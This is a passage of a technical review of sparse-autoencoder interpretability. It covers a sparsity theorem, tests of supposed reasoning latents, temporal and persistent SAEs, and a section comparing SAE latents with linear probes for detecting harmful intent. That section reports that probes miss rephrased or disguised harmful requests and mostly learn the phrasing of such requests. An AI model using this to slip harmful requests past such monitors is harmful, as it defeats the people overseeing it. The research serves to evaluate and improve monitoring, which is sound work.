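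Suppose an SAE has one latent for each direction and chooses the values that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty with weight λ. Because the directions are perpendicular, each latent can be solved separately. Its value is the component along its direction, moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if the component is smaller than λ/2. The cue keeps a value of a − λ/2. The varied part consists of n components with a typical size of b/√n, so more of them fall below λ/2 as n grows.

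The theorem puts a limit on what survives. On average, the squared length of the latents for the varied part is at most

b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / (2b)

where u is the threshold divided by the typical size of one component. If λ/b is 0.3, the results are:

| Directions (n) | u | Bound on the share kept | Exact share kept | Components above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.75 | 80% | 26% | 45% |
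| 100 | 1.5 | 17% | 4.6% | 13% |
| 400 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.3% |

The exact shares follow from a formula in the proof. In all three cases, a cue as strong as the whole varied part (a = b) keeps 72% of its squared length. With 400 directions, the SAE therefore keeps most of the cue and loses almost everything else, even though it has a latent for every direction. This effect depends only on how many directions the variation covers, whereas absorption requires one concept to imply another.

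### What the theorem assumes

Ma and colleagues use the model to motivate their experiments and don't present it as a description of real SAEs. The model covers only how latent values are chosen and assumes a perfect set of directions, so it doesn't show which directions training would find.

The normal distribution matters because it spreads the variation thinly over all n directions on every token. If each token instead used four of the 400 directions, with a strength of 0.5b each, the total variation would be the same, but every component would be far above the threshold of 0.15b and the SAE would keep most of the variation. SAEs are designed for this situation. The theorem therefore applies to reasoning only if the variation between traces isn't sparse.

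The model also assumes that all traces share only the cue, since g averages to zero. If a language model had a direction for reasoning itself, that direction would be a second fixed component, and a latent could represent it as easily as the word "wait". The theorem shows what happens if no such direction exists or if it is too weak, but it can't show that either condition holds.

The effect is also much weaker without an L1 penalty. Ma and colleagues prove that a TopK SAE keeps at most a share of K/n × (2 ln(2n) + 2) of the varied part. For K = 50 and n = 400, this comes to 192%, so the bound sets no limit. The 50 largest of 400 normally distributed components hold about half of the total squared length. Of the SAEs Ma and colleagues tested, only the one for a DeepSeek model was trained with an L1 penalty. The others use JumpReLU or TopK.

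### Adding words to ordinary text

The experiments cover 22 configurations, which differ in the language model, the layer, the reasoning texts or the method of ranking latents. The six models have 2 to 12 billion parameters. The reasoning texts are worked solutions to difficult mathematics problems and written-out reasoning about general questions. The ordinary text comes from the Pile.

Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from each collection, in passages of 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in every passage. They ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference between the two collections' averages divided by the standard deviation. In nearly every configuration, they kept the top 100 as candidates.

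For each candidate, they found the tokens and short sequences on which it was most active, and inserted a few of these into ordinary passages. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them or replacing other words. They then classified each candidate by the largest increase that any of the eight produced. These are the ranges over the 14 main configurations:

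| Class | Increase in activation (d) | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% |

The first three classes together make up 45–90% of the candidates, the figure Ma and colleagues emphasise. It includes latents whose average activation rose by only a fifth of a standard deviation, so it overstates how many latents a few words can fully activate. The result also depends on the model. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, only 1–8% of candidates were strongly token-driven, and about half were context-dependent.

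Activation values give a better idea of the size of the effect. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the candidates' median activation was 26 on ordinary text, 69 after the insertion and 144 on reasoning text, so the inserted words closed about a third of the gap. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, which would suggest that the words closed nearly all of it, but a few latents with very large values dominate those averages.

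An inserted cue such as "wait" or "let me" at the start of a passage can also be some real evidence that reasoning will follow, and a language model may use it that way. A latent that represented "this text is reasoning" could then activate before any reasoning had taken place. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, putting the tokens at the front was the most effective method for 70% of the candidates. The test shows that words can be enough to activate a latent, but not that the latent represents only those words.

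Comparing the two collections of reasoning texts gives stronger evidence against most of the candidates. A latent for reasoning in general should rank highly on both, but in the Gemma 3 models the two lists of 100 candidates shared only 11 to 32 latents. Most candidates must therefore respond to something specific to mathematics solutions or to the style of the general answers.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

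Ma and colleagues examined the context-dependent candidates further with the help of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, taking up to 20 from each configuration. The procedure for each latent was:

1. Gemini reads passages that strongly activate the latent and proposes what the latent detects.
2. It writes five texts that fit this description but contain no reasoning. A text counts as a false positive if it activates the latent more than half as strongly as the best reasoning passage does.
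3. It rewrites five of the reasoning passages in different words. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation falls below 5% of that maximum.
4. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, or until it has three false positives and three false negatives, and then decides whether the latent represents reasoning.

None of the 248 latents from the main configurations or the 117 from three other models passed. Three quarters of the searches that Ma and colleagues tallied ended within two rounds, so at least three in ten attempts of each kind must have succeeded.

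Some latents closely follow a style of writing. One latent in Gemma 3 4B activates on planning in a reasoning trace, but also on a text about stocking a break room that uses words like "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly". Another responds to "separately" and "individually", whether the subject is multiplication or packing china. In one reasoning passage, the writer notes that Jane has seven stickers and gives four away, and concludes that subtraction is needed. A paraphrase with the same arithmetic but without "I need to" did not activate the latent.

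Some of these cases are open to dispute. Working out how to pack china, and what to wrap first, is planning, which is arguably a kind of reasoning. Ma and colleagues count such texts as free of reasoning because they describe physical tasks. A latent that responded to plans of every kind, in any wording, would be an abstract feature even though it failed this test. The paraphrases are stronger evidence against the latents, since a latent for planning shouldn't depend on the words "I need to". But some paraphrases change more than the wording. The paraphrased sticker problem begins with the statement that it "requires basic arithmetic", so the text describes a solution instead of working towards one. A latent for deliberation could reasonably be inactive there.

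### How much the failures show

The standard is deliberately strict. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a latent has to activate reliably on reasoning, stay inactive on other text that uses the same phrases, and remain active when the reasoning is reworded. It fails if a model used to search for counterexamples finds three of each kind. Even the latent that Chanin and colleagues described as a good detector of words starting with S misses the word "short", so a similar search would probably find flaws in many useful latents. Ma and colleagues don't report how often their candidates are wrong on text that wasn't written to cause errors. Applying the same procedure to latents with well-established meanings would show how hard it is to pass.

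The choice of candidates also limits what the result shows. Ranking latents by their highest activation in a passage favours those that peak sharply on one word over those that stay moderately active over a long stretch. A dense latent may be active somewhere in nearly every passage, so only the height of its peaks could distinguish reasoning from other text, a problem shared by automated interpretability scores. In addition, 12 of the 14 main configurations use SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, whose training penalised frequent latents. A dense latent for reasoning was therefore very unlikely to appear among the candidates, and its absence is weak evidence about whether the model has a dense feature for reasoning.

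Reasoning may also not be a single feature. Checking a calculation, considering a special case and giving up on an approach have little in common, and a model could represent each separately. Ma and colleagues accept this possibility, and also that the information may be spread over many latents or combined with word cues in one latent. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tested backtracking, where a model abandons one line of thought for another. It reports that an SAE trained on averaged passages recognised 66% of the cases that lacked the usual words, compared with under 5% for token-level SAEs.

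### Whether steering reveals reasoning latents

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason. Starting with ten words typical of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, they looked for latents that were active from two tokens before such a word to three tokens after it, favouring latents that responded around several of the words. They judged that 46 of the top 200 latents represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

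Because this method starts from words, it can't separate reasoning from its vocabulary. Galichin and colleagues therefore also steered the model, adding a latent's direction to the activations at twice its highest value. Ma and colleagues did the same, at the same strength, with the top three candidates from layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B:

| Study | Test | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
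|---|---|---|---|
| Galichin and colleagues, seven latents | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 53.3% | 56.7–66.7% |
| | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 50.0% | 46.5–54.0% |
| Ma and colleagues, three latents | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 10.0–26.7% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6–33.3% |

The studies used different language models and latents, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither result is strong evidence. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest improvement was four more problems solved. Galichin and colleagues also picked the latents for this comparison after trying all 46 on another mathematics test, where only nine raised accuracy by at least half a point. In the other study, the drop from 37.9% to 13.6% suggests that steering damaged the model's answers in general.

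Even if steering a latent reliably improved scores on reasoning tests, that would not show that the latent represents reasoning. Steering a latent for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and then check its work, as it had learned to do after that word. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple wording changes raised scores on such tests.

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) looks for latents that separate good solutions from bad ones. A boxed final answer appears in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. A classifier given only the text separates the two groups about as well as the selected latents do, which suggests that the latents mostly detect whether a solution is complete.

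### A linear probe for harmful intent

Smith and colleagues compared how well SAE latents and a linear probe detect harmful intent. The probe learns its direction from labelled examples, so it doesn't depend on the SAE having learned the concept. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT and a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. They disguised some harmful requests to make the task harder. They also placed some harmful texts inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words, so that alarming content did not always mean harmful intent.

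They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new disguises and new harmless tasks. The measure was the AUC, which here is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one:

| Detector | On the kinds of prompt used in training | On new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single latent | clearly below the probe | usually below the probe |
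| About 20 latents combined | nearly perfect | clearly below the probe |

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite on the new prompts, because they thought a detector using a few meaningful latents would be less likely to depend on accidental differences between the datasets. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The latents did not capture all of the information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations did almost as well as one trained on the original activations on familiar kinds of prompt, but scored 0.048 lower on new kinds, or 0.039 lower with the further-trained SAE. On the new kinds, the probe on the original activations ranked about one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 20 to 25 for the probe on the reconstructions. This tests the SAE more fairly than looking for a single latent does, because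 the probe could use everything the SAE had kept.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations and expect more than one to be true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, or it may depend on the judgement of whoever labels the prompts. The SAE may lack some of the necessary latents or represent them imprecisely. It may also have equally good latents for accidental cues, so a small set of latents would be no more reliable than a probe.

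The latents helped find such cues. An early version of the training data contained questions only among the harmless prompts, and one of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks. This is an example of the problem Ma and colleagues describe, in which comparing two sets of texts picks out a fixed surface cue. The researchers removed the difference in questions, which probably also helped the linear probe.

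The gap also appears on tasks other than detecting harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE latents with simpler methods on many classification tasks. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, the latents outperformed the simpler methods only rarely, mainly when many labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data, and they did better on simple concepts for which the SAE had one clearly relevant latent.

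### Whether the probe reads more than words

A linear probe has no sparsity prior over latents, but it can still rely on word cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar datasets. The same probes detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data.

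Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the requests with harmless content and kept the grammar the same. The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these sentences as harmless. When they changed the phrasing as well, the figure rose to 83–100%. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased.

Smith and colleagues' probe was probably more robust because its training data included disguised requests and harmless tasks with alarming content, and the team had removed some accidental cues. The measures also differ, since Wang and colleagues count correct decisions at a fixed cut-off, while an AUC can be high even if all the scores shift on a new dataset.

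In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for four models on 450 prompts, with alarming words in both the safe and unsafe prompts. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from another source, the probes fell to 0.67–0.84 and the text classifier to 0.64. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. They clearly detect something beyond the words, but part of what they detect is the appearance of harm.

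Probes that monitor long conversations as they unfold have a similar problem. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that a few high-scoring technical terms often decided whether a probe flagged a conversation. Requiring several passages to support the decision raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to earlier methods, at the same rate of false alarms.

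Sparsity therefore isn't the only possible reason a latent responds to word cues. A probe will also use a word if it separates the training examples. Researchers can attribute this behavior to the SAE only by comparing the latent with a probe trained on the same examples, as Smith and colleagues did.

### Word cues and dense concepts

The result for harmful intent shows that a linear combination of a model's activations can contain information that a few latents miss. It doesn't show that the model has a single feature for harmful intent, because a probe's direction can be the sum of many rare, narrower directions for different kinds of harm and ways of asking.

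It also doesn't show how often the direction is active. A probe gives every token a score, with no natural threshold above which the concept counts as present. Smith and colleagues got similar results from the highest score in a prompt and from the score on the marker that ends the user's turn, and they suspect that the model gathers the relevant information at that marker. The AUC would be the same whether the model represented harmful intent only there or throughout the prompt. In a harmful prompt of 100 tokens, the feature would be active on 1% of the tokens in the first case and could be active on close to 100% in the second.

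In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for backtracking. They averaged the activations of the base model Llama 3.1 8B at tokens shortly before a reasoning model backtracked, then subtracted the overall average. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's did not. The direction did not directly promote the words "wait" or "but", so it seems to represent something more abstract than those words.

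Ward and colleagues call the direction "densely present" in the model's activations. It was sometimes present without backtracking and sometimes absent when backtracking occurred, and they think it is one of several signals that the model combines. But they counted it as present wherever an activation had a positive component along it after the average was subtracted, which would be true of about half of all tokens for a typical direction. The finding is therefore weak evidence for a dense concept, although it shows that a direction can affect reasoning without standing for a particular word.

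The idealised SAE in the theorem shows how a concept can be easy for a probe to read and still look rare. With 400 directions, each component varies by about 0.05b and the threshold is 0.15b. Suppose that reasoning shifts the activation on every token by 0.1b along one of these directions, and that ordinary text has the same variation without the shift. A linear probe along that direction would have an AUC of 0.92. A latent with the same direction would have an AUC of about 0.58, because it would be active on only 16% of reasoning tokens, even though the concept is present on all of them, and on 0.1% of other tokens.

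Activation frequency doesn't appear anywhere in the theorem. What matters is how strong a concept is along each direction on the tokens where it occurs. The number of directions and the number of tokens can vary independently:

| | Present on few tokens | Present on many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One stable direction | Arabic script | distance from the start of a sentence |
| Variation over many directions | possibly harmful intent in ordinary text | possibly reasoning in the output of a reasoning model |

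A sparsity prior makes an SAE less likely to learn the concepts in the bottom row, even the rare ones, and the SAE may learn only the words that signal them. It can still learn a frequent concept that has one strong direction, as the dense latents for position show. The entries in the bottom row are guesses because none of these studies measured how many tokens carry the concept. To measure this, researchers would need people to mark where reasoning or harmful intent begins and ends in a text, and would then have to compare the model's activations inside and outside those boundaries.

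## Concepts that persist over a text and the assumption of independent tokens

Reasoning, harmful intent, topic, speaker and tone usually apply to a whole stretch of text. A latent that tracked such a concept would stay active over many consecutive tokens. Standard SAEs treat every token separately, so nothing in their training favours such latents. Two methods from 2025, Temporal Feature Analysis and Temporal SAEs, use the order of the tokens to look for lasting concepts. Both pick up events, subjects or speakers that ordinary latents capture less well. But a concept can fill a whole document and still be rare in a corpus, and neither study reports how often these concepts occur overall.

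### What the loss assumes about neighbouring tokens

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) read the SAE loss as a Bayesian estimate. Such an estimate starts from a prior, P(z), which gives the probability of each set of latent values before anyone has seen the activations. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the probability of the activations given the latents:

P(z | x) ∝ P(x | z) × P(z)

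The most probable z is the one that minimises −log P(x | z) − log P(z). If reconstruction errors follow a normal distribution, the first term is the squared error, up to a constant factor. The second term must then be the sparsity term. For a text of T tokens, an SAE adds up the sparsity terms one by one:

−log P(z₁, …, z_T) = λS(z₁) + … + λS(z_T) + constant

The exponential of a sum is a product, so

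P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λS(z₁)) × … × e^(−λS(z_T))

The prior's joint probability has a separate factor for each token, so the tokens are independent. A latent that is active on one token is therefore no more likely to be active on the next. The factors also have the same form, so the expected number of active latents is the same at the start of a text as 1,000 tokens later. TopK requires the same number at every token. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number vary, but neither builds in a change with position.

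An invented example shows how much this matters for a lasting concept. Suppose a topic applies to 10% of tokens. One prior treats the tokens as independent. The other has a memory: the topic starts on a new token with a probability of 1 in 900 and, once started, continues with a probability of 99%, which also gives 10% overall. The penalty is the drop in the log prior compared with never activating the latent:

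| Latent is active on | Penalty with independent tokens | Penalty with memory |
|---|---|---|
| one run of 100 tokens | 220 | 12 |
| 100 isolated tokens | 220 | 1,140 |

The independent prior does not distinguish between the two patterns. An SAE therefore doesn't penalise long runs as such, but it applies the full penalty to a persistent latent on every token, as if the topic were new each time.

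The estimate depends on the activations as well as the prior, and the activations can outweigh the prior. Attention has already added information from earlier tokens to each activation the SAE receives. If a topic has its own strong direction, a latent can stay active for as long as the topic lasts. Sun and colleagues' context-binding latents stay active over long runs of tokens, even though they come from SAEs with this same prior.

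### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues compared the assumption with activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position. They took the activations at, say, the 100th token of many texts, scaled them to length 1 and computed

dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine between activations from different texts)

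This measure equals k when the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

They use the dimension to approximate how many concepts an activation contains, and conclude that later tokens need more latents. However, the formula compares different texts, so the dimension can rise without any single activation becoming more complex. Suppose each activation contains exactly one topic feature, and the model can distinguish 10 topics after a few words and 1,000 after a few hundred. The dimension then grows from 10 to 1,000 while the number of features per token stays at one.

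The L0 of the Llama Scope SAEs is a more direct but still imperfect measure. It rose by only about a tenth when the documents became eight times as long.

Lubana and colleagues' second measurement was of how much of an activation is already present in the context. They found the combination of the preceding tokens' activations that came closest to the current token's activation. With 500 tokens of context, such combinations explained up to 80% of the variance.

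This shows a strong overlap, but the method picks the best combination after seeing the current activation, so it doesn't predict that activation. Five hundred vectors also span up to 22% of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, whatever they represent. Some of the overlap must come from repeated words, since any 500 tokens of English contain many commas and "the"s. Dooms and Wilhelm found that activations in GPT-2 small usually stay similar when the model sees only the last three tokens, so much of what an activation shares with its context could be local information that happens to recur.

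### Nearby activations with different latents

Lubana and colleagues also argue that a tight sparsity limit splits gradual changes across different sets of latents. Suppose the activations near some point vary smoothly in m directions, but the SAE can use only K latents at a time, with K smaller than m. As long as the same K latents are active, the reconstructions lie in a flat region of at most K dimensions, which cannot cover all m directions. To keep the error low, the SAE has to switch latents as the activation moves, so nearby activations can have different active latents.

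Suppose activations have equal length and can point in any direction in a plane, and an SAE can use only one latent at a time. With twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart, every activation is within 15 degrees of a latent, so the squared error is at most 7% of the activation's squared length. Activations at 14 and 16 degrees are almost identical, but they activate different latents. If the tone of a text drifts gradually through 90 degrees, four latents activate one after another. If all directions are equally common, each latent is active on about 8% of tokens, even though the model uses the plane on every token.

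A common property can also look rare in this way, but it is uncertain how much this affects real SAEs. The argument depends on how many directions activations vary in around a single point, while the measured dimension describes variety across texts. The switch also need not happen near every activation if some error is acceptable. In the example, activations at 3 and 5 degrees share a latent.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

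Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

1. An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and forms a weighted average of their codes. This is the predictable code, which has no limit on how many latents it uses.
2. The decoder turns the predictable code into a vector, and the method subtracts this vector from the activation.
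3. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE explains what is left with a few latents. This is the novel code.

The assumption of independent tokens now applies only to the novel code. On web text, the two parts together explain 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same share that a BatchTopK SAE explains.

The predictable part makes up about 80% of the reconstruction's length, and Lubana and colleagues connect this with the 80% they found in the context. But the two figures measure different things, because the predictable part explains only 17% of the variance on its own, against 66% for the novel part. A large vector that is the same for every token would have a similar effect, since it would be perfectly predictable and add a lot of length without distinguishing one token from another.

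For stories, the researchers separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves and measured how similar each code was to them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Code | Similarity to the slow half | Similarity to the fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The researchers then had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear breaks between events. Predictable codes were much more alike for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Novel codes and standard SAE codes showed little similarity between tokens, even within an event. When the researchers grouped tokens by their SAE codes, the groups mostly reflected the words themselves, with instances of "and" grouped together.

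Part of this difference follows from the design, because the predictable code is an average over earlier tokens, and averages change slowly whatever goes into them. Neighbouring tokens also usually belong to the same event. Applying a simple moving average to ordinary SAE codes would show how much the method gains from learning which earlier tokens matter.

The second test uses garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, and the sentence means that old people crew it. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions like "The sailors man the boat". For each, they measured how similar the codes for the subject, verb and object were to one another. The predictable code gave nearly the same pattern for both kinds of sentence, while the SAE codes varied widely. The researchers conclude that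 the predictable code captures the correct structure.

The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. Gemma 2 2B processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't depend on "the boat". At that point, the model can at most keep both interpretations open, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge. A code that changed little from word to word would also give similar results for both kinds of sentence, even if it contained no grammatical information.

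In a two-dimensional map of the codes from 1,000 chats, the predictable codes formed separate regions for the user and the assistant, and a single conversation followed a smooth path. The standard SAE codes jumped around, and their regions overlapped more. The speaker's role is a good example of a lasting, context-dependent concept. However, the map covers only the first 350 tokens of each chat, and most of the chats have a single exchange in that window, with the user's words first and the assistant's second. A code for position alone would therefore also separate the two speakers fairly well.

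A further test involved changing the model's behaviour on a prompt that was a random walk over nine words arranged in a grid. The model learned from the walk which words were neighbours. Replacing part of the last activation with the predictable code for another word changed the next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words, while no standard SAE code did so for any word.

Whether abstract features are common depends more on what the predictable code contains. About 2,000 latents take part in it, but in the texts Lubana and colleagues examined, their combined activity varied in only about 20 to 30 directions, compared with about 400 for the novel code. The lasting information seems to occupy a small space that the model uses all the time, much like the dense subspaces in ordinary SAEs. Because so many latents share so few directions, individual latents probably don't have separate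 meanings. The examples of interpretable latents, such as those for optimism and slang, all come from the novel code.

The method also worked less well in late layers. At layer 26 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed for the next token, so the assumption of independent tokens may suit those layers better. Sun and colleagues' best context-binding latents likewise came from the middle layers.

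### Temporal SAEs

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses an entirely sparse code but rewards some of its latents for persisting across tokens. Its SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B have about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 20 are active per token. The first 20% of the latents form a high-level group, which has to reconstruct the activation on its own, as in a Matryoshka SAE. The rest form a low-level group, which helps reconstruct what the high-level group misses.

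The new element is a contrastive loss on the high-level group. Training uses batches of N pairs of neighbouring tokens, each pair from a different place in the training text. If hᵢ is the high-level code of the second token in pair i, gᵢ that of the first, and s the cosine between two codes, the loss for pair i is

−log [ e^(s(hᵢ, gᵢ)) / (e^(s(hᵢ, g₁)) + … + e^(s(hᵢ, g_N))) ]

A second term does the same with the roles of h and g reversed. The loss is low when a token's code resembles its neighbour's and differs from the codes in the other pairs.

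The comparison with other pairs prevents a trivial solution in which the high-level latents never change. It also penalises concepts that most texts share. Suppose each pair activates only its own topic latent, with a value of 1, so codes from different pairs have a cosine of 0. If all pairs also share a latent for formal prose, again with a value of 1, codes within a pair are no more alike than before, but the cosine between different pairs rises to 0.5 and the loss goes up. The method thus favours concepts that last within a text and distinguish it from others. A lasting concept found in nearly every text will be learned only if it improves reconstruction enough to offset this penalty.

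On Gemma 2 2B, Temporal SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs both explained 75% of the variance and scored 0.83 on automated interpretability. The high-level latents in the Temporal SAEs changed more smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by dividing each latent's largest jump between neighbouring tokens by the change in the activation. This ratio averaged 0.10 for the high-level latents and 0.15 for the low-level ones, compared with 0.15 for the first group of latents in the Matryoshka SAE and 0.12 for the rest.

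They also trained probes on the latents to predict three properties of tokens from exam questions: the subject, such as European history; which question the token came from; and its part of speech. Temporal SAEs did better than the other SAEs on the first two, with little or no loss on the third. Variations on the method for Pythia-160M changed the accuracy of probes with five latents as follows:

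| Variation | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a random earlier token instead of the neighbour | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half of the latents in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A plain penalty for differing from the neighbour, without other pairs | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Better recognition of the question is unsurprising, because the loss trains the latents to tell texts apart. Recognition of the subject is a fairer test, because two history questions count as different texts during training and nothing rewards the SAE for giving them the same latent. The improvement in recognizing the subject suggests that some high-level latents represent meaning shared by different texts.

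Temporal SAEs don't solve the other problems of SAEs. On the first-letter test for absorption, the average share of absorbed cases was 0.24 for Temporal SAEs and 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs. Some latents still follow set phrases. In a Temporal SAE for a mathematics model, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found one latent for "we can write" and another for the standard wording that introduces a final answer.

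### Whether the methods find only what they reward

If training rewards latents for staying active, their persistence is weak evidence that the model itself has lasting features, because the reward could produce it. Persistence in SAEs trained without such a reward would be stronger evidence.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this persistence in ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. They measured how far activations extended along a latent's direction at tokens after the latent was active, compared with the average token. As a control, they joined sentences from different documents, which kept each sentence intact but removed the common subject. The signal faded roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of about 0.32 in real documents and 0.9 in the mixed ones. With those exponents, the signal at 100 tokens is 23% of its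 strength at one token in a real document, but less than 2% in a mixed one.

So the persistence comes from the text and the model rather than from a special loss. The measure tracks the latent's direction, which can carry a signal even when the latent is inactive. But it doesn't distinguish a concept that persists from one that recurs, so a latent for the word "bank" would score well in an article about banks.

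*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measured how many consecutive tokens the 1,000 most frequently active latents in each layer stay active for. These runs became longer with depth, mostly in the first half of the model, and then levelled off. For a typical latent, 5–11% of runs ended in a gap of just one token before the latent became active again. Such gaps can arise when a weak activation briefly falls below the SAE's threshold, and they make a lasting concept look more fragmented than it is.

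Luo and colleagues also designed an SAE that can use persistence without being rewarded for it. Each latent j has a state that combines its previous state with its new activation:

stateⱼ(t) = rⱼ × stateⱼ(t−1) + (1 − rⱼ) × activationⱼ(t)

Training adjusts rⱼ, a number between 0 and 0.999, only to improve how well the states reconstruct the activations. With rⱼ = 0.99, half of a state remains after 69 tokens, and with rⱼ = 0.5, half remains after one. After training, most latents had short memories, and a small minority had long ones. Luo and colleagues found that a probe on the latents with the highest rⱼ predicted the current subject of a text nearly as well as a probe on latents chosen using the subject labels.

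This partly answers the objection. Lasting information exists and helps reconstruction, although it matters little for most latents. The slow latents were harder to explain from individual tokens, scoring 0.79 for interpretability on Gemma 2 2B against 0.89 for the fast half. Luo and colleagues found that slower latents receive new activations disproportionately often at punctuation and conjunctions, so the tokens that activate them reveal little about the subject they track.

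Rewarding persistence doesn't guarantee it either. When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs, the high-level and low-level groups did not clearly differ in persistence. On Pythia-160M, the high-level latents were less smooth than the low-level ones, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues had reported.

Persistent SAEs also show how much activation frequency depends on what counts as active. On an average token, about 22 latents receive a new activation, but 400 to 500 have a state above zero. With 16,384 latents, the mean frequency is 0.14% by the first count and 2.4–3.1% by the second. The second count is probably too high because it includes states that have decayed almost to zero, but the first leaves out every token on which a topic continues without a new activation.

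### Common in a document and common in a corpus

Even perfect detection of lasting concepts would not show that they are common. Imagine a corpus of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each:

| Concept | Documents that contain it | Share of tokens in those documents | Share of tokens in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping | 2 | 90% | 0.18% |
| Court rulings | 40 | 90% | 3.6% |
| Storytelling | 200 | 90% | 18% |
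| Commas | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |

The first three concepts last equally long wherever they occur, but only storytelling would produce a dense latent. A perfect latent for beekeeping would be active on nearly every token of two documents but would still be much rarer overall than a latent for commas.

Individual lasting concepts can also be rare even when every token has several of them active. Suppose every document has five topics that apply throughout, drawn evenly from a list of 5,000. Every token then has five active abstract features, a quarter of the latents that can be active at once in an SAE with k = 20, but each feature is active on only 0.1% of tokens. A histogram of activation frequencies that shows mostly rare latents is therefore compatible with a model that represents abstract concepts on every token.

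This distinction limits what measurements of persistence can show. *Beyond Token Scale*, for example, compares how often a latent is active in two adjacent passages of one document with how often it is active in two passages from different documents. A positive difference is a good sign of a lasting concept, but the difference is zero for any latent that is active in every passage, even a meaningful one.

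Bhalla and colleagues don't report how often their high-level latents activate, but the design limits the average. There are about 3,277 of these latents, so even if they used all 20 activations on every token, each would be active on an average of 20/3,277, or 0.6%, of tokens. The typical high-level latent must therefore be rare across the corpus, however long it stays active within a text. A few could still be dense, most likely those for broad properties such as storytelling or dialogue, which apply to many documents but not all.

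## Training on averaged turns and passages

Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAEs reward latents for staying active from one token to the next, but they still encode each token separately. Two studies from 2026 instead average a model's activations over a chat message or a passage and train an SAE on the averages. The sparsity prior stays the same, but the limit on active latents now applies to each message or passage instead of each token. SAEs trained this way have more latents for topics, style and reasoning. This doesn't show that the concepts are common, because averaging changes what activation frequency measures.

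### What survives in an average

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, work with turns, which are single messages from the user or the assistant in a chat. For a turn of L tokens, they compute

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_L) / L

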